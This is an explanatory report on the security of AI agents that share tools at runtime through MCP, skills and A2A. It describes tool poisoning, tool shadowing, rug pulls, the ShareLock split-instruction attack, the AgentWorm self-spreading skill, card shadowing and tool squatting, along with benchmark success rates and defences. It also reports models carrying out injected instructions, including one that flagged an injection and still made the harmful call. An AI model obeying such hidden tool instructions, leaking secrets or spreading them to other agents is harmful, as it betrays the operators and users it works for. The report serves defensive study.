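# Security and trust when AI agents share tools at runtime

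## How AI agents share tools at runtime

An AI agent is a program in which a language model pursues a goal through a series of actions, such as reading a request, looking something up, checking the answer and sending a message. The model itself only produces text. To do anything else, it needs a tool, which is a function outside the model that the agent can call, such as a database query, a script or a web service. Developers used to set an agent's tools before it started work. Many agents can now add tools while they are running, and some of those tools come from other agents, including agents that belong to other companies. The receiving agent must then decide mid-task, perhaps with nobody watching, how much to trust code or a service that is new to it.

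Suppose a retailer's purchasing agent is ordering ceramic mugs from a factory in Vietnam and needs to know the import duty. A shipping firm's freight agent, which is quoting for the transport, offers it a tool that looks up tariffs. A software publisher wrote the tool and listed it in a registry, a catalogue where people and agents find tools. The freight agent is the sharing agent and the purchasing agent is the receiving agent. The shipping firm and the retailer are their operators, the organisations that run the agents and answer for them.

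### How a model calls a tool

A model does not normally read a tool's code. It reads a tool definition, which gives the tool's name, a description in ordinary language and the format of the input. The definition of the tariff tool might look like this:

```json
{
  "name": "lookup_tariff",
  "description": "Returns the import duty for a product, given its customs code, country of origin and destination.",
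  "inputSchema": {
    "type": "object",
    "properties": {
      "product_code": { "type": "string" },
      "origin": { "type": "string" },
      "destination": { "type": "string" }
    },
    "required": ["product_code", "origin", "destination"]
  }
}
```

The layout follows the Model Context Protocol (MCP), the open standard by which a server offers tools to an agent. *Tools* (Model Context Protocol, 2026), a part of the specification, also allows a definition to include a display title, icons, an output format, and annotations about the tool's behaviour, such as whether it only reads data. A tool's publisher writes its annotations, and the specification requires agents' software to treat them as untrusted unless they come from a trusted server.

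A call then runs as follows.

1. The host program, which is the software that runs the model and connects it to the outside world, asks the server for its tools. The server returns their definitions.
2. The host puts the definitions into the model's context, the body of text that the model reads before it produces anything.
3. When the task calls for a duty rate, the model emits a call. This is a short piece of structured text with the tool's name and the inputs: `lookup_tariff`, customs code 6912.00, origin Vietnam, destination United Kingdom.
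4. The host reads the call, may check it against rules or show it to a person, and sends it to the server. The server runs the code.
5. The server returns the result. The host adds it to the context, and the model carries on from there.

Because the host carries out the calls that the model proposes, a rule in the host can stop a call the model has already written. Outside text can reach the model twice in this sequence, as a tool definition in the second step and as a tool result in the fifth. Both times it enters the same context as the task instructions.

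MCP lets the model find and call tools based on its own understanding of the situation. Under the specification, a human "should" always be able to refuse a call. In technical standards, "should" marks a recommendation rather than a requirement, so a host that never asks a human to approve a call still conforms.

### MCP, skills and A2A

Anthropic introduced MCP in November 2024 to reduce the need for custom connectors. *Towards Secure Agent Skills* (Li, Wu and colleagues, 2026) explains that connecting M applications to N tools could take up to M × N separate integrations, or 500 for ten applications and fifty tools. With a shared protocol, each application and each tool needs only one. A July 2026 release removed sessions from the protocol, so each request is now independent and carries its own credentials. At that point, the maintainers counted close to half a billion monthly downloads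 of their main software kits (Model Context Protocol, 2026). The figure shows heavy use by developers, but automated builds also download these kits, and it does not measure the number of users or running agents.

A skill is an installable package of written instructions, often with scripts, that gives an agent a new ability. Agent Skills' *Specification* defines it as a folder with one required file, SKILL.md, which contains a name, a description of at most 1,024 characters, and then free-form instructions. The agent loads a skill in stages. At startup it reads only the name and description of every installed skill. If the model judges a skill relevant to the task, the agent reads its full instructions, and it opens other files or runs scripts only when the instructions call for them. Li and colleagues point out that when the agent runs a script, the output enters the model's context but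 the source code does not.

Anthropic launched skills in October 2025 and published the format as an open standard that December. By October 2026, more than 70 agent platforms had adopted it, and developers had published a million skills, with nearly 280 million installations, according to Anthropic's *Donating Agent Skills to the Agentic AI Foundation* (2026). Jones, in *Agent Skills*, attributes the skill and installation totals to a single public registry, skills.sh, so they would exclude skills that companies share in-house.

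The Agent2Agent protocol (A2A) is an open standard that agents use to find one another and hand over tasks. Google published it in April 2025, and its first stable version followed in March 2026. *A2A v1.0* (Ghumare, 2026) reduces the protocol to four objects: agent cards, messages, tasks and artifacts. An agent card is a file at a fixed web address that sets out what an agent can do, where to reach it and how to log in. Another agent reads the card and sends a message, and the remote agent opens a task. The task moves through states such as "working" or "input required" until it ends, usually with an artifact, which is the finished product. The client cannot see the remote agent's tools, memory, model or plan at any stage. Agent cards have a field called "skills", but it only advertises abilities and contains nothing to install. More than 150 organisations back the protocol, and *A2A joins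 AAIF's open agentic stack* (Agentic AI Foundation, 2026) lists supply chains among its current production uses.

*Toward Trustworthy Autonomous Science* (Ferreira da Silva, Abolhasani and colleagues, 2026) calls MCP vertical, because it connects one agent to many tools, and A2A horizontal, because it connects agents to each other. Passing a tool from one agent to another involves both kinds of connection. None of A2A's four objects is a tool, but a message can contain text, raw data or a web address, so a freight agent could send the address of an MCP server, or a whole skill, inside an ordinary message. A2A would deliver it without any special step for evaluating it. The Agentic AI Foundation, which Anthropic, Block and OpenAI founded in 2025 under the Linux Foundation, now hosts all three standards. MCP moved there in December 2025, A2A in August 2026 and skills in October 2026.

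### Hashes, signatures and access tokens

Most of the mechanisms for trusting a shared tool rest on a few older devices from computer security.

specification.website's *Agent Skills discovery* describes a draft convention in which a publisher posts an index of its skills at a fixed web address, with the SHA-256 hash of each. A hash is a short value of fixed length computed from a file, and even a slight change to the file gives a completely different value. Nobody knows a practical way to construct two different files with the same SHA-256 hash. An agent that has received one of the skills from somewhere else can therefore compute the hash of its copy and compare it with the hash in the index. If the two match, the copy is the file listed in the index. However, an attacker who can replace the file at the publisher's address can usually replace its hash too, so the check is reliable only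 if the index has not been tampered with.

A digital signature lets users detect whether someone without the publisher's private key has altered a file. The publisher creates a pair of mathematically linked keys, keeps the private key secret and shares the public key with everyone. The publisher then uses the private key and the file's hash to compute the signature. Anyone with the public key can check that the signature matches the file, but producing a matching signature requires the private key. A valid signature therefore shows that the holder of a certain key approved exactly these bytes. Linking that key to a company takes separate evidence, and a publisher can still sign a faulty or harmful file.

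An access token is a credential, a string of characters that lets its holder use a service within stated limits. The retailer might log in to a tariff service once and obtain a token that allows lookups, forbids changes to the account and expires at midnight. The purchasing agent attaches the token to each request, and the service checks the limits, which developers call scopes. An MCP server may list only the tools that the caller's scopes permit. Many tokens are bearer tokens, which work for anyone who holds them.

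### Five ways to pass on a tool

The freight agent could share its tariff lookup with the purchasing agent in at least five ways, which differ in whose machine runs the code and whose credentials the code uses.

| Form | What the purchasing agent receives | Whose machine runs the code | Whose credentials it uses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Remote tool | A server address and a tool definition | The shipping firm's | The shipping firm's for the data behind the tool; the retailer's token if the server requires a login |
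| Installable skill | A folder of instructions and scripts | The retailer's | The retailer's: whatever the agent's account on that machine can reach |
| Registry recommendation | A name or a link | The publisher's or the retailer's, depending on the entry | The retailer's, for the login or on the machine |
| Access token | A credential for a service that the freight agent already uses | The service provider's | The shipping firm's |
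| Agent as a service | An agent card | The shipping firm's | The shipping firm's for its own tools; the retailer's to log in, if the card requires it |

With a remote tool, the risk to the retailer lies mostly in the data it sends and receives. The tool's code cannot access the retailer's files, but the shipping firm learns which products the retailer is about to import. A skill's scripts, by contrast, sit next to the retailer's own documents and passwords, though the agent that shared the skill need not see any of the data. The skill standard does not specify how much the scripts can access, so this depends on the software around the agent. Li and colleagues note that the same skill runs in a sandbox, an isolated environment, on Anthropic's Claude API, but with the user's full local privileges in its coding agent Claude Code, which has since added optional isolation. The first two rows of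 the table are also less distinct than they appear, since an MCP server can run locally with the user's access to the system. A retailer that installs such a server is in much the same position as one that installs a skill.

When the freight agent recommends a tool, it sends only the name, and the purchasing agent fetches the tool itself from a registry. Much of the security then depends on the registry, and registries vary widely. Some are public, such as skills.sh. Jones also describes in-house marketplaces, including one at the payments company Block with hundreds of skills and one at Brainlabs, where people review each submission before it goes out to the agents.

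*VeriGrey* (Zhang, Kang and colleagues, 2026) describes MCP and ClawHub, a marketplace of skills for the personal assistant OpenClaw, as ways for agents to discover and select tools automatically when a fixed set is too small for the task. Installing a skill means copying a folder to the right place, so an agent that can run commands can install one that nobody asked for, unless its operator has blocked that step.

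Handing over a token is the most unusual of the five forms, because the purchasing agent then acts with the shipping firm's authority. If it is a bearer token, the purchasing agent's requests look to the tariff service like the shipping firm's own. When the freight agent offers itself as a service, the purchasing agent may never learn that a tariff tool exists. It sends a question over A2A and gets an answer, and the freight agent need not disclose which tool produced it. The forms can also be combined. For example, a skill can include instructions to call a remote server, so accepting one tool brings in a second.

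### What the purchasing agent has to settle

Suppose the freight agent chooses the third form and sends a link to the tariff tool's registry entry. The purchasing agent and the software and people around it have five questions to answer before the first lookup.

1. Who is offering the tool? The message names the shipping firm's freight agent as its sender, but anyone can type a name. A2A now has signed agent cards for this purpose.
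2. May that agent offer it? The shipping firm may have authorised its agent to quote freight prices and nothing more.
3. Is it the tool that its publisher released? A name proves little here. MCP asks for tool names to be unique only within one server, so two servers can each offer a `lookup_tariff`, and even the servers' own names may coincide. Signatures and hashes help, as do registries that check who owns a name.
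4. What does the tool do? The description promises a duty rate. The code might also keep a copy of every query, or return a wrong rate for some countries.
5. What should it be allowed to do here? A lookup needs three short inputs and perhaps a connection to one server. It does not need the retailer's supplier contracts or the power to place orders.

Answering one of these questions does not settle the others. The real freight agent, acting within its instructions, can pass on the exact file that the publisher signed, and the file can still leak every query. A stranger with no authority can point to a tool that works perfectly. Unlike the other four, the fifth question cannot be answered by examining the tool or its history. The retailer has to decide it, and can keep the permissions narrow even when the other answers are uncertain.

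## How a shared tool can do harm

The tariff tool could harm the retailer through text that leads the purchasing agent's model to act against the retailer's wishes, or through code that does damage directly when it runs. The harmful text or code may already be in the tool when the retailer accepts it, or someone may add it later, which makes four cases.

| | Present at acceptance | Added later |
|---|---|---|
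| Text that the model reads | The tool's description includes a line asking the agent to attach the retailer's supplier contracts to every lookup. | The description is clean at first. A month later the server sends a new version with the line about supplier contracts. |
| Code that runs directly | The script looks up the duty rate and also copies the passwords stored on the retailer's machine. | The script is clean at first. An update adds the step that copies the passwords. |

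Tool poisoning means hiding instructions for the model in a tool's definition or output. A post-approval change is any change to a tool after its user has approved it, and developers call a malicious one a "rug pull".

A check that catches one of these cases can miss the others. CrowdStrike's *How Agentic Tool Chain Attacks Threaten AI Agent Security* (2026) points out that static code analysis, which examines a program without running it, finds nothing wrong with a tool whose only fault is in its description. Reading the description does not show what the script does. Neither check covers later changes unless someone repeats the check. MCP does not tie a description to a fixed version, so a server that passed an audit may behave differently afterwards, as *MCPThreatHive* (2026) notes. Remote tools are the hardest to recheck because the shipping firm can rewrite the code on its server while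 keeping the same name, description and input format, and the retailer has no copy of the code to compare.

Either a tool's publisher or an outsider can make it harmful. *Systematization of Knowledge* (Gaire, Gyawali and colleagues, 2025) describes developers who alter their own tools after users install them, and outsiders who slip tampered installers or updates into the supply chain.

### Why a model may obey a description

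A remote tool's code cannot open the retailer's files, but a poisoned tool description can get the model to open them, because the description enters the model's context and the model can already call other tools that read files and send email. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) describes a demonstration by the security company Invariant Labs, in which a malicious tool's hidden instructions directed an agent to read configuration files and login keys and include them in a harmless-looking input. Because the agent had access to those files and the tool did not, the attack is an example of the confused deputy, a program tricked into using its own authority for someone who lacks it.

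A model can't simply ignore all orders in tool descriptions, because honest descriptions are full of them. The tariff tool's publisher might reasonably tell the agent to use the six-digit customs code, or to confirm the country of origin before calling the tool, and the tool works better if the model obeys. *Spoofing the Toolbox* (2026) reports that PromptLocate, a published detector of injected instructions, flagged every benign tool description in a test as malicious.

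Models also seem to give a tool's description more authority than other text from the tool. *Same Payload, Different Channel* (Syed and Yasaei, 2026) tested ten open-weight models on cases that included 50 with a malicious instruction in a tool's description and 24 with one in a tool's result. The five models whose developers advertise tool or agent use as a main aim of training carried out the instruction in 53.3% of the description cases and 6.7% of the result cases. The five general-purpose models did so in 46.0% and 16.7%. With the malicious instruction removed and the tools left in place, no model made the harmful call. The description and result cases followed different templates, however, so their wording may explain part of the gap.

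A second comparison in the same study put identical malicious text in either the user's message or text from a tool, with the same tools available in both cases. Both types of model followed the text less often when it came from a tool, but the drop was 35.8 percentage points for general-purpose models and only 11.6 points for agent-trained models. All ten models had open weights, and the conversations were single exchanges in English with simulated servers, so the exact figures may not carry over to commercial agents.

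Better training could widen the discount, but *AI Agents May Always Fall for Prompt Injections* (Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian, 2026) argues that it cannot solve the whole problem. Some import duties depend on who made the goods. If the tariff tool's description asks for the manufacturer's name, the tool may need it to give a correct answer, or the publisher may be compiling a list of the retailer's suppliers. The wording could be identical in both cases. The paper argues more generally that an attacker can always supply a claim that would justify the requested action if it were true. An agent that cannot check such claims must accept some false ones or reject some true ones, so no fixed rule stops every attack without also blocking legitimate work.

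They present this argument as informal, and it depends on the agent having no way to check. The retailer could look up whether the duty on mugs varies by manufacturer, or prevent supplier names from leaving its systems. Their experiments do show how little the text alone reveals. They wrote 4,200 pairs of business emails that differed in a single clause, which in one version claimed that the recipient's assistant already had authorisation to act. Two of Meta's injection detectors distinguished the versions about as well as chance. The experiments used emails rather than tool definitions, but a false claim of authority can appear in either.

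### How one tool's description alters the use of another

The model reads the definitions of all its tools before it chooses one and fills in the inputs, so any description can influence any call. Suppose the tariff tool's description includes an instruction to copy purchase orders to an outside address for customs records. When the agent sends an order to the mug factory with the retailer's own email tool, a stranger receives a copy, even though the retailer has reviewed the email tool and nobody has changed it. This can happen even if the agent never calls the tariff tool. CrowdStrike and others call this tool shadowing.

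*A First Look at the Security Issues in the Model Context Protocol* (2025) describes a test of shadowing on three coding assistants, Cursor, Windsurf and Cline. The malicious description replaced the recipient of an email, and the attack worked in most combinations of assistant and model. By default, most of the host programs in the study showed the user a short summary and collapsed the inputs of each call. A user who glanced at the screen would probably have seen that the agent was sending an email, as requested, but not the new address.

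Blocking only the server that supplied the description does not prevent shadowing, because the harmful call goes to the trusted mail server. *On the Relative Security of Prompt Injection* (2026) proves this formally in a simplified model of an agent. A stricter rule prevents shadowing in the same model. Once the agent has read any untrusted description, it keeps only the tool that sends mail to the intended recipient. The model has a separate sending tool for each recipient, but a real email tool accepts any address, so the retailer's host program would have to check the address in every call.

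### How often tool poisoning succeeds

*MCPTox* (Wang, Gao and colleagues, 2025) is the first large benchmark of tool poisoning, built from 45 real MCP servers with 353 genuine tools. In each of 1,348 cases, the researchers added a poisoned tool to a server's list, gave the model an ordinary request and recorded its tool calls. They counted an attack as successful if the model used a genuine tool to carry out the poisoned tool's hidden instruction, so the poisoned tool itself never had to run.

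Across 20 model settings, the attacks succeeded 36.5% of the time on average, and 72.8% of the time against OpenAI's o1-mini, the most vulnerable model. Shadowing attacks that changed the inputs of another tool succeeded most often, at 46.7% on average. Two other types, which led the model to call a tool that the task did not need, averaged 36.7% and 26.7%. Wang and colleagues suggest that an altered input is harder to notice because the model is still calling the tool that the user's request requires. The models rarely refused, and even Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which refused most often, did so in fewer than 3% of cases. When an attack failed, the model had usually ignored the instruction.

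Turning on step-by-step reasoning raised the attack success rate against one small model, Qwen3-8B, from 14.0% to 41.8%. Wang and colleagues conclude that more capable models are often more vulnerable because they are better at following instructions. They also found that attacks written for tool results do not transfer easily to tool descriptions. When they put malicious text from an older benchmark of poisoned tool results into descriptions, almost none of it worked on Qwen3-8B. They reason that a result is the newest text the model sees, whereas a description is one fixed entry among many. Together with Syed and Yasaei's figures, this suggests that malicious instructions in a description work well only when an attacker has written them for that location.

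MCPTox recorded the calls that models wrote but did not check whether any data left the machine. In *MCP Tool Poisoning in Agentic AI Frameworks*, Shaikh and Montaruli (2026) ran the calls their models wrote. They tested 18 models in 12 set-ups, which were 11 agent frameworks (software libraries for building agents) and OpenAI's programming interface alone. With 45 attack scenarios, this made 9,720 combinations. Each agent had access to a legitimate server with tools for files and web requests, a malicious server, and a folder containing a planted secret. A separate web server stood in for the attacker and logged whatever arrived.

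The attacks succeeded in 22.9% of the valid runs, or 2,113 times, but the evidence of harm varied within that total:

- In 64.9% of the successful attacks, the agent carried out a call that the attacker wanted, such as reading the planted file.
- In another 23.0%, a request reached the attacker's web server without the secret.
- In the remaining 12.1%, the secret itself arrived.

The secret reached the attacker's web server in 255 runs, fewer than 3% of valid runs. That figure probably understates the danger. In another 1,067 runs, the agent called a tool on the malicious server, and the tool appeared to send data onward but did not. In a real attack, the malicious server would already have had whatever the agent passed to the tool.

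Success rates varied widely by model, from 0.4% for Claude Fable 5 to 49.7% for Amazon Nova Pro. Anthropic's three newest models in the test all stayed below 2%, while two older ones, Claude Haiku 4.5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, were at 12.5% and 14.5%. For Mistral, the rate rose from 21.6% for Mistral Large 2 to 43.7% for Mistral Large 3. The pattern Wang and colleagues saw in 2025, in which more capable models were more vulnerable, no longer holds in general. Shaikh and Montaruli think the most likely explanation is how much effort each developer puts into safety training.

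The low rates may understate the risk. All 45 scenarios build on published techniques, so a model may have seen similar attacks in training, and an attacker who adapts to a particular model could do better. The study also did not measure how well each model did the task without an attack, so a model that seldom managed to call tools would look resistant. This might partly explain why DeepSeek-R1 fell for 70.9% of the attacks in MCPTox but only 3.6% here, though the two studies also used different attacks. A model may also recognise an attack and still carry it out. In four of its ten failed runs, Claude Sonnet 5 described the text as a prompt injection and then made the harmful call.

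The frameworks added almost no protection. In nine of the twelve set-ups, attacks succeeded between 23.4% and 26.1% of the time, and none inspected the descriptions it passed to the model. Pydantic AI had a lower rate, 16.6%, because it rejects two tools with the same name, which happened to block 14 scenarios. AG2 had the lowest rate, 4.6%, because it rarely completed the outgoing calls that the attacks needed. Shaikh and Montaruli also wrote a simple scanner that looks for instruction-like phrases, encoded text and unusual length. It rejected 20 of the 45 scenarios and wrongly flagged 9 of 125 harmless descriptions. It flagged six of those nine because they referred to another tool, as harmless descriptions often do.

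The researchers sent five reports to four organisations, which rejected all five. LangChain's maintainers answered that their library should pass on a server's information unchanged. Microsoft replied that the documentation for its AutoGen framework describes MCP servers as trusted. That assumption is reasonable when a company's own engineers choose the servers, but much weaker when another company's agent suggests one during a task.

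### Instructions split across several tools

A reviewer who reads each tool's description has a fair chance of spotting a malicious instruction if one description contains all of it. *ShareLock* (Liu, Han and colleagues, 2026) describes an attack that splits the instruction across the descriptions of several tools, so that each part looks harmless. The attack uses Shamir's threshold scheme, a standard cryptographic method for sharing a secret among several holders.

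The scheme works as follows. To split a secret number s so that any k shares recover it, one picks a random polynomial f(x) = s + a₁x + … + aₖ₋₁xᵏ⁻¹ and gives each holder one point on its curve. Any k points determine the polynomial, and its value at x = 0 is the secret. With k − 1 points, every possible secret remains equally likely. If k is 2, for instance, the curve is a straight line. Two points fix the line, but a single point could lie on a line through any value of s. (Real implementations use whole-number arithmetic with remainders instead of ordinary curves.)

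A reviewer who sees fewer than k of the descriptions therefore cannot work out the hidden instruction, even with unlimited computing power. Removing one or two tools may not help either, as long as k remain. The shares do nothing until the attacker updates a server to add a trigger that leads the agent to put them back together. Liu and colleagues tested the attack in four multi-tool scenarios, with several mainstream models and two MCP client programs, and report an average success rate above 90%. The attack was also better than single-tool attacks at evading detectors that examine tool descriptions.

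ShareLock spans two of the four cases, since the shares are present at acceptance and the trigger arrives later. The mathematics hides what the shares mean but cannot hide a later change to a description, so a host program that holds every altered definition for review should at least catch the update. The retailer also can't fully assess the tariff tool by reviewing it alone, because what the tool does can depend on the other tools already in the agent's context.

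Attackers can split code in a similar way. *Early Detection of Distributed Backdoors in Multi-Agent LLM Systems* (2026) recreates an attack in which four poisoned tool calls return their normal results, each with an encrypted fragment of a program attached. The fragments are meaningless characters to the model, which continues its task. After the run, a separate program collects the fragments from the agents' records, joins them and executes the result. The two rows of the table can therefore overlap, since this attack is delivered as text but does its harm when it runs as code.

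### When agents pass on the harmful tool

In the attacks so far, the harm comes from whoever runs or supplies the tool. Agents can also spread the harm, sometimes by accident. *MCPXKIT* (2025) describes an agent with access to a malicious addition tool that secretly reads the user's files. When the user asks for a subtraction tool, the agent may write one with the same hidden behaviour because it uses the existing tool as a template.

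In *AgentWorm*, Zhang, Wei and colleagues (2026) studied deliberate spread by building a worm for the personal assistant OpenClaw. A worm is a harmful program that copies itself from one machine to the next. Each trial began with an agent that the researchers had infected and a healthy agent that could exchange messages with it. The infected agent had three attempts, of up to eight conversational turns each, to get the healthy agent to write new instructions into its own configuration file, which OpenClaw loads at every start. No human was involved in these exchanges.

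The infected agent shared a web link, recommended a skill from the ClawHub marketplace, or sent the instructions directly in a message. The researchers combined these three routes with three kinds of harmful action and five language models, and ran each combination 50 times, for 2,250 trials. A trial counted as a success only if the instructions stayed in the file, took effect after a restart and led the newly infected agent to pass them on. In a separate test, the researchers let the infection spread from agent to agent for up to five steps.

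| Route | Success rate | Average steps before the chain ended (maximum five) |
|---|---|---|
| Recommended skill | 82% | 4.8 |
| Direct message | 55% | 3.0 |
| Web link | 51% | 4.1 |
| All routes | 63% | – |

Recommending a skill worked best overall. Four of the five models accepted the harmful skill and passed it on in 87% to 91% of trials. The fifth, Kimi-K2.5, did so in 53%. Installing a skill normally involves following its setup instructions, so a request that might look odd in a chat message seems routine there. Agents also pass a skill on as a file, which stays the same at every step. Direct messages grew vaguer and less commanding along the chain because a language model reworded them each time.

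In the running example, the freight agent would also be compromised. It could be the shipping firm's real agent, with a valid login and a good record going back years, and still recommend a tariff skill that had infected it the day before.

A controlled testbed can show that such an attack is possible and where it fails. Zhang and colleagues ran an unmodified release of OpenClaw and confirmed the harmful action by checking for the files it left on the machine, rather than relying on the agents' own accounts. They also reset everything between trials so that they could compare routes and models fairly. The testbed cannot show how fast a worm would spread among real users. The researchers infected the first agent themselves, used default settings and put the malicious skill in place beforehand. The channels carried no other conversations, and no person was there to notice a strange request.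 The researchers expect slower spread and lower success rates outside the laboratory. They also projected an outbreak among 40,000 agents, in which 95% or more end up infected if their owners only occasionally clean them up. This projection is an illustration rather than a forecast, because it assumes that every agent meets five others in each round and that the laboratory success rates hold.

The attack also works on Hermes Agent, a separately developed assistant. An adapted version succeeded in 57% of 60 trials, compared with 91% for the skill route on OpenClaw with the same model. Hermes scans skills at installation and loads their full instructions only when it needs them. The scanner blocked the original harmful actions every time but let through all of the researchers' reworded versions.

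Zhang and colleagues then tested several defences on OpenClaw with four of the models. Written warnings in the agent's own instructions helped somewhat. The strictest set, which told the agent never to change its configuration because of a message, a web page or a skill's setup steps, lowered the overall attack success rate from 65% to 37%, but half the attacks by skill recommendation still worked. Limiting which commands the agent could run stopped the harmful actions completely. However, the attacker's instructions still got into the configuration file in 75% of trials, and agents passed them on in 70%. An operator who saw no damage could therefore be running an agent that infects others.

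Running the agent's tools in a sandbox reduced the worm's success to zero for every model and route. The sandbox was a disposable container, so the worm's changes to the configuration file disappeared when the session ended. This protection does not depend on the model's judgement, but it only stops attacks that need to make changes that last beyond the session. Shaikh and Montaruli point out that a sandbox does not keep poisoned descriptions out of the model's context, and an agent could still send away any data it can reach during a session.

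OpenClaw already includes the sandbox as an option. Zhang and colleagues checked whether people used it by collecting OpenClaw configuration files posted publicly on GitHub, a code-sharing site. Of these, 36 were backups of users' own settings and 14 came from active deployments. None of the 50 turned on the sandbox, and none restricted commands. The sample is small, and people who publish their settings may not be typical. Many of them had still thought about security, since 29 of the 36 backups required a login to contact the agent. A login keeps out strangers but not the worm, which arrives through conversations the agent has already accepted.

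## Deciding whether an agent may offer a tool

When the freight agent's message about the tariff tool arrives, the retailer has to settle three separate matters. Identity is whether the message really comes from the shipping firm's freight agent. Authority is whether the shipping firm allows that agent to offer this tool. Reliability is whether the message gives the retailer good reason to believe what it claims about the tool. Any one of them can hold while the other two fail:

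- **Identity alone.** The real freight agent sends the message. However, the shipping firm set it up only to quote prices, and the agent copied its claims about the tool from a web page without checking them.
- **Authority alone.** The shipping firm does allow its freight agent to offer this tool. But the message comes from an impostor using the freight agent's name, and it falsely claims that the tool covers every country.
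- **Reliability alone.** A stranger's agent poses as the freight agent and sends a link to the tool. It attaches test results signed by a laboratory that the retailer already trusts, and the results are correct.

The stranger's tool may be good, but authority to offer it matters when something goes wrong. If the tool returns the wrong duty and the retailer underpays customs, the retailer can take the matter up with the shipping firm only if the firm authorized the offer.

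### How a signed agent card works

A2A addresses identity through the agent card, a file that describes an agent and gives its address. To request a transport quote, the purchasing agent first reads the freight agent's card. *Card Signing*, part of the documentation for the agent-building library AG2, points out that this happens before the two sides have established any trust. Someone who swaps the card can redirect the purchasing agent's requests to another machine, remove a login requirement or advertise abilities that the real agent lacks. Ghumare describes an attack called card shadowing, in which the attacker copies a trusted card and changes only the address.

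A digital signature on the card can expose such changes. The *Agent2Agent (A2A) Protocol Specification* makes signatures optional, and in AG2's library the developer has to turn on signing and checking separately. The shipping firm takes four steps to sign its card.

1. It puts the card into a standard form. Two programs can write the same card with the fields in a different order or with different spacing, and each version would have a different hash. The firm leaves out any existing signatures and certain fields that only repeat a default value. It then applies the rules of Rundgren, Jordan and Erdtman (2020), in *JSON Canonicalization Scheme (JCS)*, which sort the fields, remove unnecessary spaces and fix how numbers and text appear.
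2. It writes a short header that names the signing algorithm and the key. The header can also give a web address where others can find the public key.
3. It encodes the header and the card as plain characters, joins them with a full stop and signs the result with its private key.
4. It adds the header and the signature to the card. A card can carry several signatures, so the firm can introduce a new key before it retires the old one.

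The first step is easiest to see in a fragment of a card, adapted from the specification's own example:

```json
{
  "name": "Freight Agent",
  "description": "",
  "capabilities": { "streaming": false, "extensions": [] },
  "skills": []
}
```

In standard form it becomes:

```json
{"capabilities":{"streaming":false},"description":"","name":"Freight Agent","skills":[]}
```

The empty list of extensions disappears because it is an unneeded default. The empty description and the empty list of skills stay because the protocol requires those fields, and `streaming` stays because the firm set it explicitly.

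The purchasing agent's software then takes the signature from the card, finds the public key, puts the rest of the card into the same standard form and checks that the signature matches. If an attacker has changed one letter of the freight agent's address, the check fails. The specification forbids using expired or revoked keys.

The check is weak because the header that gives the public key's address arrives with the card. An impostor can create a new pair of keys, put the public key on its own website, write that address in the header and sign a card that names the shipping firm as its provider, and the signature will match. The specification describes signatures as a way to confirm that a card comes from the claimed provider, but they can do this only if the retailer already knows which keys belong to that provider.

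For this reason, the specification allows clients to keep their own store of trusted keys. The retailer could obtain the shipping firm's key when the two companies sign their contract and accept no other key for that firm. Bernstein's *Signed A2A message receipts* documents a similar check in a small software project. Before the software accepts a task from another agent, it verifies the agent's card against the web domain of the card's declared issuer and checks whether that issuer is on the operator's trusted list.

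### What a valid signature leaves open

With such a list in place, a valid signature shows that the holder of the shipping firm's key approved this card. The signature does not cover the messages that the freight agent sends afterwards, including the one that offers the tariff tool. A2A protects those in transit with an encrypted connection, and the specification recommends that the client check the server's certificate. However, the retailer still has no signed offer to show anyone else later.

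The card also contains little information about authority, and it has no standard field for the tools that an agent may pass on to others. A2A's rules on authorisation mostly concern requests. The agent that receives a request must authenticate the sender, and then applies its own policies to decide what the sender may do. In the running example, the purchasing agent makes the request and the freight agent offers the tool in its reply, so the retailer would have to add its own check that the freight agent may make such an offer.

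A signature also doesn't make the contents of a card true or safe. Ghumare notes that a card's descriptions and example prompts can contain instructions aimed at the model that reads them, and a provider can sign those too. He advises developers to verify the signature first and then decide separately whether to give work to the organisation that owns the key. Similarly, the check in Agent Community's *PKA Endpoint Proof*, part of a separate standard for finding agents, proves that a server holds a certain key, but it does not authorise an action or describe what the server can do.

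### Tool squatting and the approved registry

An attacker can imitate the tool instead of the freight agent. *Securing GenAI Multi-Agent Systems Against Tool Squatting* (Narajala, Huang and Habler, 2025) defines tool squatting as deceptively registering or representing a tool to mislead other agents or exploit the way they find tools. The name comes from domain squatting, in which someone registers a web address that people would expect another organisation to own. An attacker might list a fake tool in a registry, run a server that imitates a well-known one, or alter the description of a genuine tool.

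Their proposed defence is a registry that only an administrator can add to. If the retailer adopted it, the tariff tool would go through these steps:

1. An administrator reviews the tool and enters its address, inputs, version and the other software it depends on.
2. The administrator also registers the purchasing agent, with a list of the tools it might use. The agent receives a credential linked to its entry.
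3. When the purchasing agent searches for a tariff tool, the registry checks this credential and returns only the tools that the retailer's policies allow it to see.
4. Before calling the tool, the agent requests access for a particular operation. The registry checks the request against a policy. An example policy in the paper allows 1,000 requests a day, within set hours, for tools above a minimum trust score.
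5. If the request passes, the registry issues a credential that works only for that tool and operation and expires after a short time. A thief who copied it would have little time to use it.

The registry calculates the trust score, for example on a scale from 0 to 100. The score depends on how current the tool's version is, whether its components have known vulnerabilities, how reliably its vendor fixes problems and whether attackers are already exploiting it. These factors mostly measure maintenance, so a new malicious tool built from up-to-date components could score well because nobody has yet reported a fault in it. Narajala and colleagues have not settled the formula or the weights.

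Under this design, the freight agent can recommend the tariff tool, but the purchasing agent can use it only if the retailer's administrator has approved it. An impostor therefore gains little by posing as the freight agent, since even the real one could not get an unapproved tool accepted. However, if the tool is new to the retailer, the purchasing agent has to wait for a person or an automated review the retailer trusts, and it may have to finish the order without the tool. Narajala and colleagues acknowledge that the administrator can become a bottleneck.

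The design is weaker against insiders. In one of the paper's examples, a rogue administrator registers a fake code scanner that requires access to every code repository, then changes the policy so that all scanning agents may use it. The proposed registry depends on a trustworthy administrator, so it would not stop this attack by itself. The paper mentions two-person review as an option, which would at least mean the rogue administrator had to find an accomplice or deceive a colleague.

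Narajala and colleagues also state that the registry does not protect against vulnerabilities in an approved tool and does not fully protect against a trusted agent that an attacker has taken over. They outline how a company could build the system but leave simulated attacks to future work, so its effect on the rate of successful squatting is unknown.

### Secure MCP

*SMCP* (Hou, Wang and colleagues, 2026) proposes an extension of MCP, the Secure Model Context Protocol, with a built-in registry and checks. The registry covers people, organisations, agents, tool servers, models and datasets. Each receives a 32-character identity code that includes its type, the authority that issued the code and the organisation that registered it. To register an agent, its developer submits hashes of its code or model, a description of its functions and the limits on its behaviour. The system checks this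 evidence and then issues a digital credential.

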